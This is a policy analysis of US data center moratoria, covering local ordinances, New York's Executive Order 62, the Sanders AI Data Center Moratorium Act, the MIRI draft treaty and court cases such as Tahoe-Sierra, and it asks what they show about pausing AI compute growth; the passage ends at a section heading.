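# What Past Building Moratoria Show About Pausing AI Compute Growth

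## What building moratoria are, and what a pause on AI compute would stop

A building moratorium is a temporary legal or administrative halt on permits, grid connections or construction for specified kinds of project. Governments have imposed moratoria on houses, nuclear and coal plants, oil wells and Bitcoin mines, and since 2019 on data centers, the large computer facilities that run internet services and artificial intelligence. Data center moratoria multiplied in the United States in 2026. By March, more than 100 local communities had enacted one and 12 states had statewide proposals under way, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. By August, the news site Heatmap had counted over 530 local laws, according to Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*, but that count also includes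 permanent bans and lesser restrictions.

Most local moratoria respond to complaints about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Some people want to stop the same buildings because they think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, and growth in computing power drives much of that advance. Compute is the processing capacity available to train and run AI models, and it depends on chips, buildings and electric power. A compute pause is a halt to the growth of compute, which a government could bring about by stopping buildings, chips or large training runs. A compute cap is a fixed upper limit on compute for one facility, one training run or a whole country. No government has yet paused compute to slow AI, so evidence about how a pause would go has to come from similar cases, and building moratoria are the closest.

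### Who imposes a moratorium, and how to compare one with another

In the United States, moratoria usually come from towns or counties, because local governments control zoning and building permits. Some local governments ban data centers outright, but a moratorium only pauses them for a set time while officials write better rules, as AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide for opponents of the industry, explains. State law limits how towns can use moratoria. According to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*, a town typically has to show why it needs the time, set a clear and limited duration (often one year at most), define the scope without discrimination, and have a valid public purpose such as health or infrastructure. States and national legislatures can also impose moratoria. New York has done so, and Tech Policy Press' *How to Use Your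 Community’s Data Center Moratorium* treats the state's moratorium as a study period.

A utility or regulator can also halt building without a law that bans it, by no longer issuing an approval. This is a de facto moratorium. For example, if the company that runs the local grid stops accepting applications for large connections, few developers will build a large data center there, even if the zoning code allows it. A de facto moratorium may have no written ordinance and no required end date.

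Five features make it possible to compare such different measures:

- what the measure stops: new applications, permits, grid connections, work already under way, or the expansion of existing sites;
- whom it exempts, by size, by use or by how far a project has got;
- how large an area it covers;
- how long it lasts;
- what ends it, which may be a date, an event, a standard or a vote (the lifting condition).

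Groton, Connecticut, placed a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet. It later permanently banned those larger than 12,500 square feet, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*. Coweta County, Georgia, chose a 180-day moratorium, the shortest the institute recommends.

Senator Raphael Warnock has proposed a data center moratorium for all of Georgia. According to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), the state would lift it only for projects that raise nobody's water or electricity bills, cause no air, water or noise pollution, and involve no nondisclosure agreements or sweetheart deals. Developers can wait out Coweta County's moratorium, but under Warnock's plan they would have to change any project that didn't meet these conditions.

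### Leakage, grandfathering, permit rushes and overhang

Every moratorium covers a limited area, so developers may build the blocked projects somewhere else, which is called leakage. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* gives this as a reason to act at state level, since a city or county that halts data centers may push them into an adjacent area with weaker protections. The leakage rate is the capacity added elsewhere because of a moratorium, divided by the capacity the moratorium prevented at home. If a county blocks 100 megawatts (MW) of data centers and developers build 40 MW of them across the county line, the rate is 40 percent. A megawatt is a unit of electric power and the usual measure of a data center's size, and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). Leakage doesn't matter to a town that only wanted to avoid the noise, but for anyone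 who wants less compute in the world, a leakage rate of 100 percent means the moratorium at most delayed construction.

Grandfathering means letting projects that already hold certain approvals go ahead despite a new restriction. Sometimes a government must allow this because the developer has a vested right, which is a legal right to build under the old rules, gained through permits or through money spent in reliance on them. ECO TIP West has sued Chatham County, North Carolina, on this ground. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* reports that the company alleges it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data center in reliance on a county zoning permit.

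Developers who expect grandfathering have a reason to hurry. A permit rush is a surge of applications from developers trying to get ahead of an expected restriction. For example, a council might announce in March that it will vote on a moratorium in June, then receive two years' worth of applications in April and May.

Overhang is capacity that builds up unused during a pause and its owners can quickly switch on when the pause ends. For example, if chip factories keep running through a two-year halt on data centers, the stockpiled chips can go into service soon after the halt ends. For AI, the size of the overhang depends on which steps in building compute the pause allows to continue.

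### How compute grows

Factories make specialized chips. Developers clear land and build a hall with cooling equipment. Utilities or on-site generators supply the power. Technicians install the chips in racks and wire them together, and some years later the operator replaces them with better ones.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware, found in October 2026 that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant.

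Those figures describe additions. The total stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. In January 2026 the stock stood above 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 GW of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.) The record for the largest AI data center has grown even faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's calculation.

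GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), citing Epoch's database, reports that construction takes between just over a year and about 3.6 years from ground-breaking to operation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so they are not the slowest. Quartz (2026) reported in May that five sites were due to reach 1 GW during the year, and that the fastest, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, was projected to need 12 months. These times are approximate because Epoch AI works from satellite images and permit filings that arrive at irregular intervals. It also assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the power or cooling equipment is missing.

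In 2025 Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that longer lead times would eventually slow the growth of AI compute. A company can rent a few existing machines immediately, but once it needs new data centers and its suppliers need new chip factories, each further expansion takes longer to plan and pay for.

| Step | Time it takes | What can interrupt it |
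|---|---|---|
| Factories make chips | Continuous output; a new factory takes years | Export bans, treaty limits on production |
| Developers build a hall | About 1 to 3.6 years until operation | Zoning and permit moratoria |
| Utilities connect power | Runs alongside construction | De facto moratoria by utilities or grid operators |
| Operators install chips | About five months from finished roof to operation | A ban that reaches work in progress |
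| Operators replace chips | After several years of service | A ban on upgrades |

An ordinary local moratorium affects only the second row, and most of the money is in other rows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion buys computer hardware. If a county stops a hall before the chips arrive, more than two thirds of the planned spending can still go elsewhere.

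Existing data centers can also hold more compute than they do now. OpenAI tripled its data center power in 2024 and again in 2025, while its compute grew around fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Better hardware accounted for the difference, raising compute per unit of power by about a third a year. An operator without new buildings or power could get part of that gain by replacing old chips with new ones. The gain would probably come more slowly, because chips tend to stay in use for several years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes this about the machines OpenAI rents.

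### The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act

The main national proposal in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced it on March 25, 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York sponsors the House version, H.R. 9442. The bill targets AI itself, unlike a county's zoning pause. Its official title refers to safeguarding the public from "the dangers of artificial intelligence", and its findings quote the heads of AI companies on mass job losses and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on the risk of extinction.

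The definition of an "artificial intelligence data center" starts with the site. It takes in all the buildings, equipment and other stationary items, server racks included, on one site or on connected sites under common ownership or control. That prevents a company from dividing one campus among several subsidiaries. The site must then meet one of two tests:

- its buildings and equipment serve to develop or operate AI models at scale; or
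- it has a maximum rated capacity or peak load above 20 MW, and its design allows either 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack or cooling that brings liquid to the hardware.

The use test sets no numerical threshold, and the bill doesn't define "at scale". An inspector could apply the hardware test without knowing what the computers do. That test would cover some machines unrelated to AI, such as a large liquid-cooled scientific supercomputer, and it would miss a 19 MW hall, which the use test might or might not cover. The 20 MW threshold is very low compared with the sites that drive growth. According to Epoch AI, the Anthropic and Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW of capacity, 55 times the threshold.

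From the day of enactment, construction or upgrading of these data centers "may not commence or proceed". The words "or proceed" stop half-built sites, which a ban on commencing alone would let finish, and the bill makes no exception for permits held or money spent. Suppose a pause had begun in January 2026, after a year in which the stock of compute tripled, and that additions would otherwise have kept growing 2.5-fold a year. Without the pause, additions would have equaled about 1.7 times the existing stock in 2026 and about 4.2 times that same stock in 2027. If the sites already under construction represented one year of deliveries, exempting them would have let through about 1.7 times the existing stock; if they represented two years, nearly six times. The two-year figure is surely too high, since some sites due within two years have not broken ground, but even the one-year figure would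 more than double the compute that the pause was meant to freeze.

S. 4214's ban on upgrades limits growth inside existing data centers. Because server racks count as part of the data center, racks of new chips in an old building seem to count as an upgrade. However, the bill does not define "upgrade", and a like-for-like repair might be allowed. Operators could keep running their current machines and training models on them, since the bill sets no limit on training.

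The moratorium ends only when Congress has passed one or more laws that meet its conditions, and one of those laws expressly ends it. The laws must ensure that the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, and that policies prevent job losses from AI and share the wealth it generates. They must also ensure that any data center built or upgraded after the moratorium doesn't raise consumers' utility bills, doesn't harm the environment or the climate, receives no government subsidy and creates union jobs, and that the affected communities have the power to reject it.

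These conditions are demanding, and the bill names nobody to judge whether a law "ensures" them. But they wouldn't bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without passing any of the safeguards. The clause's main effect is that the moratorium would continue if Congress deadlocked, and no agency could end it by certifying that the industry had met a standard.

The text has less detail on enforcement and includes no fines. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering its power, water, noise, jobs and finances, among other things. The Secretary could also issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance.

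The last part of the bill is meant to keep the paused activity from moving abroad. The Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit exports of computing hardware (chips, computers, networking equipment and storage) for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that Congress must pass. The ban would also cover re-exports and transfers within such a country. It would start on the day of enactment, before the United States itself had those laws, so nearly every country would probably fail the test at first. Sanders's office presents the ban as a way to stop a global race. It may not hold, but no county or state has a comparable tool.

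The bill has not become law, though its support widened in November 2026. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reported that a group of sitting and incoming House members called for its passage after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Newsweek reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had also called for a moratorium. Supporters have different aims. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke about energy prices, the strain on the grid, pollution and health, while Hawley had earlier cosponsored a bill to make data centers provide their own power supply. A law that made data centers cover the costs they impose might satisfy much of this coalition without meeting the moratorium bill's conditions on AI safety. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that demanding accountability is not the same as being prepared to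 halt construction nationally, and called a nationwide moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response" to a genuine problem about who pays.

### Proposals that limit chips, training runs or models

Treaty proposals focus on computing itself. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drafted text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed recent version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) a likely cause of human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States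 and China to lead the agreement and nearly every other country to join. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a run uses. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would not need approval. The draft would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train existing models further. The technical body that administers the agreement could grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medicine.

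These limits are low. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train, 500 times the draft's maximum, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above that maximum. They deliberately set it low because algorithms improve. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's 5×10²⁶ in under six years, and a fixed cap would by then have stopped very little. The draft therefore also bans research into better AI methods, though Scher and colleagues say such a ban is normally a bad idea. A halt on buildings would also become less effective as algorithms improve, and S. 4214 does not restrict research.

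To make the training limits enforceable, every group of connected chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. The 16-chip cutoff follows from the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed in a low-precision format need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with an undeclared cluster could make only slow progress toward a forbidden run. Under the same assumptions, New Carlisle, with computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 24 minutes. The world already has far more compute than a forbidden run requires, and a moratorium on new construction would leave all of it in place.

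Existing data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, and keep serving existing models. Chip factories could keep working under monitoring, and the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could limit total annual production so that no country stockpiles enough chips to break out of the agreement quickly. Scher and colleagues think monitoring the factories is feasible because the supply chain depends on a few firms: Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They acknowledge that keeping the chips creates a problem of overhang, because a country that left the agreement with its chips might build a superintelligence before others could react. If governments decommissioned the chips and the supply chain instead, rebuilding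 might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept some overhang so that people can keep using present-day AI.

The agreement would have unlimited duration. No article sets out when the restrictions would be lifted, but the suggested conditions are: a years-long record of solved problems in alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that the field's methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Amendments would need consensus on the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in force against the other's wishes. A country could withdraw after 12 months' notice, during which it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. After withdrawing, it would still face what the draft calls protective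 actions, up to military strikes on AI hardware.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a much shorter statement that has drawn far more signatures, about 134,000 according to the institute's website. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Prince Harry, Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Of the five features, the statement specifies only what to stop and what would end the prohibition.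 It leaves the means to governments and doesn't mention chips, buildings or thresholds. An open letter from March 2023 had asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that the groups want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models. The request does not cover construction or chip production. If a judge granted it and the companies kept building, they would have the new capacity ready when the order ended.

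## The legal record: how US moratoria are enacted, whom they exempt and how courts treat them

### The building halt at Lake Tahoe

A government that stops construction may have to compensate the landowners, because the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires payment when a government takes private property for public use. The leading case on whether a moratorium counts as a taking is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). It arose at Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, where runoff from new roofs and driveways was feeding algae and clouding the water. In 1980 the two states told a joint planning agency to write a stricter land-use plan. The agency fell behind schedule and halted building on the most sensitive land for 32 months, from August 1981 to April 1984, while it worked on the plan. An association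 representing some 2,000 landowners sued, as did about 400 people who had bought vacant lots there, mostly to build a house one day.

The owners relied on *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which the Court had held that a rule removing all economic use of land is automatically a taking. They argued that they had lost all use of their land for 32 months and that the government owed them compensation for that time. The Court disagreed, six to three. The majority reasoned that ownership extends over time as well as area, and that judges must consider the whole of it. A lot that nobody may build on for 32 months recovers its value when the halt ends, so its owner has not lost everything. If owners could treat the blocked months as a separate piece of property, every delay in granting a building permit would be a total taking.

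Owners can still sue under an older test, from *Penn Central* (1978), which weighs the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. The Tahoe owners lost on that test at trial and did not appeal that ruling. The trial judge noted that people around the lake waited 25 years on average between buying a lot and building on it, and that they had "plenty of time to build" before a crackdown that almost everyone saw coming. A data center developer would have a stronger case under this test, because someone who plans to open a hall two years after breaking ground, with loans and chip orders timed to match, loses much more from a 32-month halt than someone who owns a lot for a retirement home. But a county that stops data centers usually still lets the owner farm the land or build a warehouse, so the automatic rule from *Lucas*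 is even harder to use than it was at Tahoe.

The U.S. Supreme Court said moratoria longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but it set no limit because the trial judge had found 32 months reasonable for so complicated a plan. It left fixed limits to state legislatures. In 2002, those limits ranged from six months in Colorado to three years in Michigan, with California, Minnesota and Wisconsin at two years.

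Neither of the agency's two halts had a firm end date. The first was to last until the agency adopted its plan, and the second had a 90-day limit that the agency then renewed. The agency adopted the plan in April 1984, after missing a mid-1983 deadline, and California sued the same day because it thought the plan too weak. A court injunction then kept the sensitive land closed until 1987. In dissent, Chief Justice William Rehnquist counted the whole period as one ban of nearly six years and noted that the supposedly permanent ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two. A compute pause that ended only when officials finished a difficult study could overrun in the same way, and under *Tahoe-Sierra* the delay alone would probably not make it unconstitutional.

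### How vested rights work

The 1980 agreement between California and Nevada also included a halt on development, which exempted anyone whose rights had vested before the agreement took effect. The requirements for gaining a vested right vary by state, and WilmerHale advises developers to obtain key permits early and document their spending.

Permits and spending both build up as a project advances. Suppose three developers are each planning a 100 MW data center when a county adopts a moratorium. The first has an option to buy a field but no permits, and has no claim to an exemption. The second has zoning approval and has paid for engineering drawings, and may have to argue its claim in court. The third has poured foundations under a valid building permit and has the strongest claim. The moratorium is therefore most likely to stop the data center that would have opened last.

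Because a data center takes at least a year or so to build, most of those that open during a one-year moratorium were already under construction when it began. If the moratorium exempts them, it will not reduce the number of openings until about the time it expires, or later. Congress is not bound by state vested-rights rules, so it could avoid this delay by stopping half-built sites, as S. 4214 would. But the Takings Clause does bind Congress, and the owners of half-built campuses could show far larger losses and firmer expectations than the lot owners at Tahoe.

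The U.S. Supreme Court defended moratoria by warning that if governments had to pay for them, many would stop using them, and landowners would hurry to build before a new plan took effect. Under the Tahoe agreement, no city or county in the basin could grant more permits in any year from 1981 to 1983 than it had granted in 1978, so a last-minute surge of applications could not raise the cap. A compute cap could also use a past year as its baseline, but even a baseline two years old would be severe because the stock of compute tripled in 2025 alone.

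### New York's bill and Executive Order 62

On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it and instead issued Executive Order 62 on July 14, which made New York the first state with a statewide moratorium. Her office said the bill was complex and needed more work, while an order would take effect immediately, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026).

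The table compares the two measures, using the bill text published by the New York State Senate and Davis Polk's summary of the order in *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026).

| | The legislature's bill | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Size covered | Peak demand of 20 MW or more | Able to consume 50 MW or more |
| What stops | Permits and other approvals from the state's environmental department | The same department's discretionary permits for construction or expansion |
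| Exempt because of progress | Sites where construction has begun; renewals and changes of existing permits | Applications that the department found complete before the order |
| Exempt because of use | Research facilities that a public research institution controls | Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care |
| What ends it | One year from the effective date | Completion of a state environmental study |

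The order covers only discretionary permits, which narrows its reach considerably. Officials may refuse a discretionary permit after weighing a project's merits, but they must grant a ministerial one if the applicant meets the stated requirements. Davis Polk notes that projects needing only ministerial approvals, such as registrations or coverage under an existing general permit for water discharges, can still proceed. The order also leaves local zoning and building permits alone. In principle, a developer could build a data center far above 50 MW with a town's approval if the design required no discretionary state permit.

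The order and the bill exempt different projects already in progress. A developer with a complete application who hasn't started construction can go ahead under the order but would have to stop under the bill. If a developer has broken ground but still needs a state permit, the bill would let the project continue, while the order holds it up if the application was incomplete on July 14.

The order's education exemption explicitly covers Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities that runs shared computers for AI research. That makes sense in a measure about water and electricity bills, but a pause meant to slow AI would have to treat such a facility much more carefully.

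Hochul has said the order will last about a year, but it has no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026). It runs until the Department of Public Service completes its study, much as the first Tahoe halt ran until the agency adopted a plan. The study must cover energy demand, air pollution, noise, water and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University quoted in Randolph's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (2026), expects getting good data to be the hardest part. Companies often report figures for individual data centers inconsistently or not at all.

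The bill has the opposite weakness. Its one-year moratorium would end on a fixed date, but the state's final environmental report, which is meant to guide new rules, would not be due until 18 months after the bill became law. If the moratorium began the day the bill became law, the department could resume issuing permits six months before the report was due.

But much of the bill would outlast the moratorium. Utilities would have to charge large data centers the full cost of serving them, and permits could be issued only three months or more after a public hearing in a host community. Starting in 2030, data centers of 5 MW or more would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources, rising to two thirds in 2035 and 90 percent in 2040. WilmerHale notes that jurisdictions often rescind a moratorium or let it lapse once permanent standards are in place, so those standards may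 matter more to developers than the pause.

Hochul had until December to approve the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction*. On December 2, Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, reported that the bill was still on its way to her desk and that many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it. The order's legal basis is less secure than a statute's would be. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists several unsettled questions, including whether a governor can suspend permit processing on her own authority and whether the order in effect creates new regulations without formal rulemaking. A signed bill would remove most of the doubt on both points, but it would not settle whether developers who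 already hold approvals or have invested heavily have vested rights, a question the firm also lists.

### The Maine veto and the November ballot measures

Maine nearly enacted a statewide moratorium before New York did. Both chambers of its legislature passed L.D. 307, which would have halted new data centers of 20 MW or more until late 2027 while a council studied their effects on the grid, the environment and electricity prices. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April 2026. In her letter to the legislature, she called a pause "appropriate" and wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project already under way in the town of Jay (quoted in Urwin, 2026, *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*). ABC News reported that the town had struggled since its mill closed, and Mills said that the project had strong local support.

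Bills in other states show that a moratorium's effect depends heavily on the condition for lifting it. According to Urwin, a Maryland bill would have stopped new data centers until the legislature passed a law on building power plants alongside them. A Virginia bill would have stopped applications for new sites until July 2028, or until utilities had connected every data center already waiting for power. Northern Virginia alone has roughly 400 campuses in operation or development, so the state could have added a great deal of computing capacity during such a moratorium. ABC News reported in mid-July that proposals in other states had not gotten far.

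Voters have gone further than most legislatures. On November 3, 2026, they decided 41 local measures on data centers in ten states. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) calls this the largest wave of such votes on record. Voters had decided six other measures earlier in the year, and three more votes were still to come. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the restrictive side won every contest except one in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them. In the other 13 contests that the restrictive side won, they presumably rejected measures that would have helped a project.

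Few of these votes created moratoria in the strict sense. The 27 approved measures include five complete bans (three in Ohio, one in California and one in Florida) and 12 partial bans, eight of them in Ohio. A ban needs no study and has no lifting condition, so it avoids the overruns seen at Tahoe. It also gives developers no reason to wait, so one who might have sat out a one-year pause will probably look for another town.

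### Three lawsuits

Developers have begun to challenge local moratoria in court. In the three disputes that WilmerHale describes, their main arguments concern state-law limits on local government and do not require courts to reopen the constitutional question in *Tahoe-Sierra*.

Hill County was the first county in Texas to adopt a data center moratorium. A developer, RCM Hill, sued in federal court for $100 million, arguing that the county had exceeded its powers because Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no zoning authority. Two weeks after adopting the moratorium, the commissioners voted unanimously to replace it with a development checklist. RCM Hill dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees. No judge ruled on the county's powers, but a $100 million claim may deter other rural counties from adopting moratoria, even if it would have failed at trial.

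ECO TIP West's vested-rights case against Chatham County, North Carolina, relies on a state statute and a county zoning permit. The company says the permit confirmed that its planned 750 MW data center was a use permitted by right, and that it spent $11 million in reliance on the permit. At Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt, a data center of that size would cost about $33 billion, so that spending is roughly one three-thousandth of the total. If the company wins, a vested right could protect a project on which nearly all the spending lies ahead, and local moratoria in the state would stop much less than they appear to. The complaint also alleges that county officials worked out the moratorium in closed-door discussions.

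The dispute in Imperial County, California, is about what counts as an emergency. California lets local governments adopt an interim ordinance quickly if they find a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. As Rehnquist summarized the law in 2002, such an ordinance expires after 45 days unless the government extends it, and it can last at most two years in total. The developer of what would be the state's largest data center argues that community opposition is not such a threat. At a hearing on July 28, 2026, the court pressed the county to identify the "irreparable harm" that justified its moratorium. The developer's argument could cause problems for many counties, because residents' anger often prompts a moratorium, and the harms they fear would come years later, once the data center is running.

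In the summer of 2026, WilmerHale reported no final ruling in either the Chatham or the Imperial case. Fast local moratoria seem the most vulnerable to legal challenge, because officials who act within days, before a developer can secure more permits, have little time to check their powers or gather evidence of harm. But taking months to prepare a sound ordinance gives developers time to rush for permits.

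### How developers can stay below a threshold

A size limit gives developers a reason to build just under it. They can shrink a project, for example from 60 MW to 49 MW in New York, or divide it into several smaller ones. Both New York measures limit this kind of division. The order treats facilities on the same or adjoining sites as one data center, and the bill counts commonly controlled facilities at one site together. A company therefore can't avoid either measure by putting four 40 MW halls side by side. It might escape the order by placing them on four separate sites a few miles apart, but it would need more land and grid connections, and the links between the machines would be slower.

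Davis Polk advised clients with early-stage projects to consider whether they could restructure them below 50 MW or qualify for one of the exempt uses. This is good evidence that developers have an incentive to do so, but neither Davis Polk nor Foley & Lardner names one that has. Foley & Lardner cautions that a project just under 50 MW could still be covered if the governor and the legislature agree on a 20 MW threshold, so a 49 MW design is risky while the bill is pending.

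A smaller data center may be a good result for ordinary environmental purposes, because it draws less power and probably makes less noise, but it could still exceed a limit on AI training. A 49 MW data center with the same hardware as the New Carlisle campus would have computing power equal to about 31,000 H100s. Under the assumptions used earlier for the MIRI draft treaty, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's maximum for a training run, in about nine hours. A threshold low enough to prevent that would cover a very large number of ordinary data centers.

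### How much building the New York order prevented

Statutes, orders and court filings establish who may build and on what terms, but they are much weaker evidence of how much building a moratorium prevented. Executive Order 62 cites nearly 12 GW of data center requests waiting for connection to New York's grid as of May 2026, more than 8 GW of which had arrived in 2025. The order did not necessarily block all of these projects, because a request for power is not a commitment to build, and some projects may have been exempt because they had complete applications, were below 50 MW or needed no discretionary permit. ABC News also noted that New York had not attracted the very largest data centers before the order. Even a fast project that the order stopped in July 2026 would have been unlikely to open before the second half of 2027, so by December 2026 the order had probably reduced the state's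 working compute little or not at all.

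## Project counts: how much US data center capacity moratoria have held up

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, estimates that New York's order has delayed nearly 1 GW of capacity. The news site Axios reported the estimate at the end of October (Davis and Olson, 2026, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*). The delayed capacity is about a twelfth of the nearly 12 GW that was waiting to connect to the state's grid in May. An estimate like this takes a lot of work, because someone has to find out which permits each project still needs, and when. Counting moratoria is easier, and many figures in the news come from such counts. The number of moratoria has risen greatly since 2025, but the capacity they are known to have delayed is small.

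### Counts of moratoria

*Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), the most detailed public inventory, identified 222 local moratoria in 30 states as of April 2026. Most concern data centers, and the rest cover battery storage, solar farms, wind turbines and cryptocurrency mining. Michael Bommarito, a legal technology researcher at the ALEA Institute, used AI research agents to help collect about 4,400 ordinances, resolutions, board minutes and news articles. Bommarito then classified the clauses in 348 moratorium texts. One moratorium may have several texts, so percentages from this classification are shares of texts, not of moratoria.

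The paper describes all 222 moratoria as enacted, but the website that presents the data, *Moratorium Nation* (2026), lists 24 of them as pending or proposed. Another 148 were in force, and the remaining 50 had expired or been replaced or rescinded.

Most of the moratoria run for 6 to 12 months, although DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted one that lasts only 100 days. Of the 213 entries with a recorded date, 59 are from 2025 and 130 are from the first four months of 2026. Few of those 130 could have expired by the end of April, so the 50 moratoria that had ended probably came mostly from the roughly 90 other entries. That would mean more than half of the older moratoria were already over.

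The website's headline totals don't show how often a moratorium became a permanent ban. They count extended moratoria as in force, and they combine moratoria that expired with those that officials replaced with permanent rules. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* gives a rough indication from another tracker, which listed 50 active moratoria and four permanent bans in spring 2026, though some of the four bans may not have begun as moratoria.

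Bommarito found that 77 percent of the moratorium texts include no exemptions and 59 percent don't define the land use they stop. These omissions make the moratoria look stricter than they are. Vested rights can protect a developer whether or not the ordinance mentions them, and an ordinance that stops only new applications doesn't affect projects the county has already approved.

Later data from Bommarito, charted by Axios, show 173 new data center moratoria in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025. In its own search of legal documents and local news reports, the technology news site The Information found more than 300 local bans, permanent and temporary, by late June and more than 500 at the start of August. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, reported in August that most states had at least one local moratorium and that most of the measures were pauses rather than outright bans.

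Bommarito also publishes a citizen's guide for people facing a data center proposal, so he is not a neutral party, but anyone can download his inventory for free and check an entry. The inventory's main weakness for estimating lost capacity is that it counts every moratorium equally. A township where nobody wants to build a data center adds as much to the total as a county with several gigawatts of planned projects.

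### How many projects the local moratoria delayed

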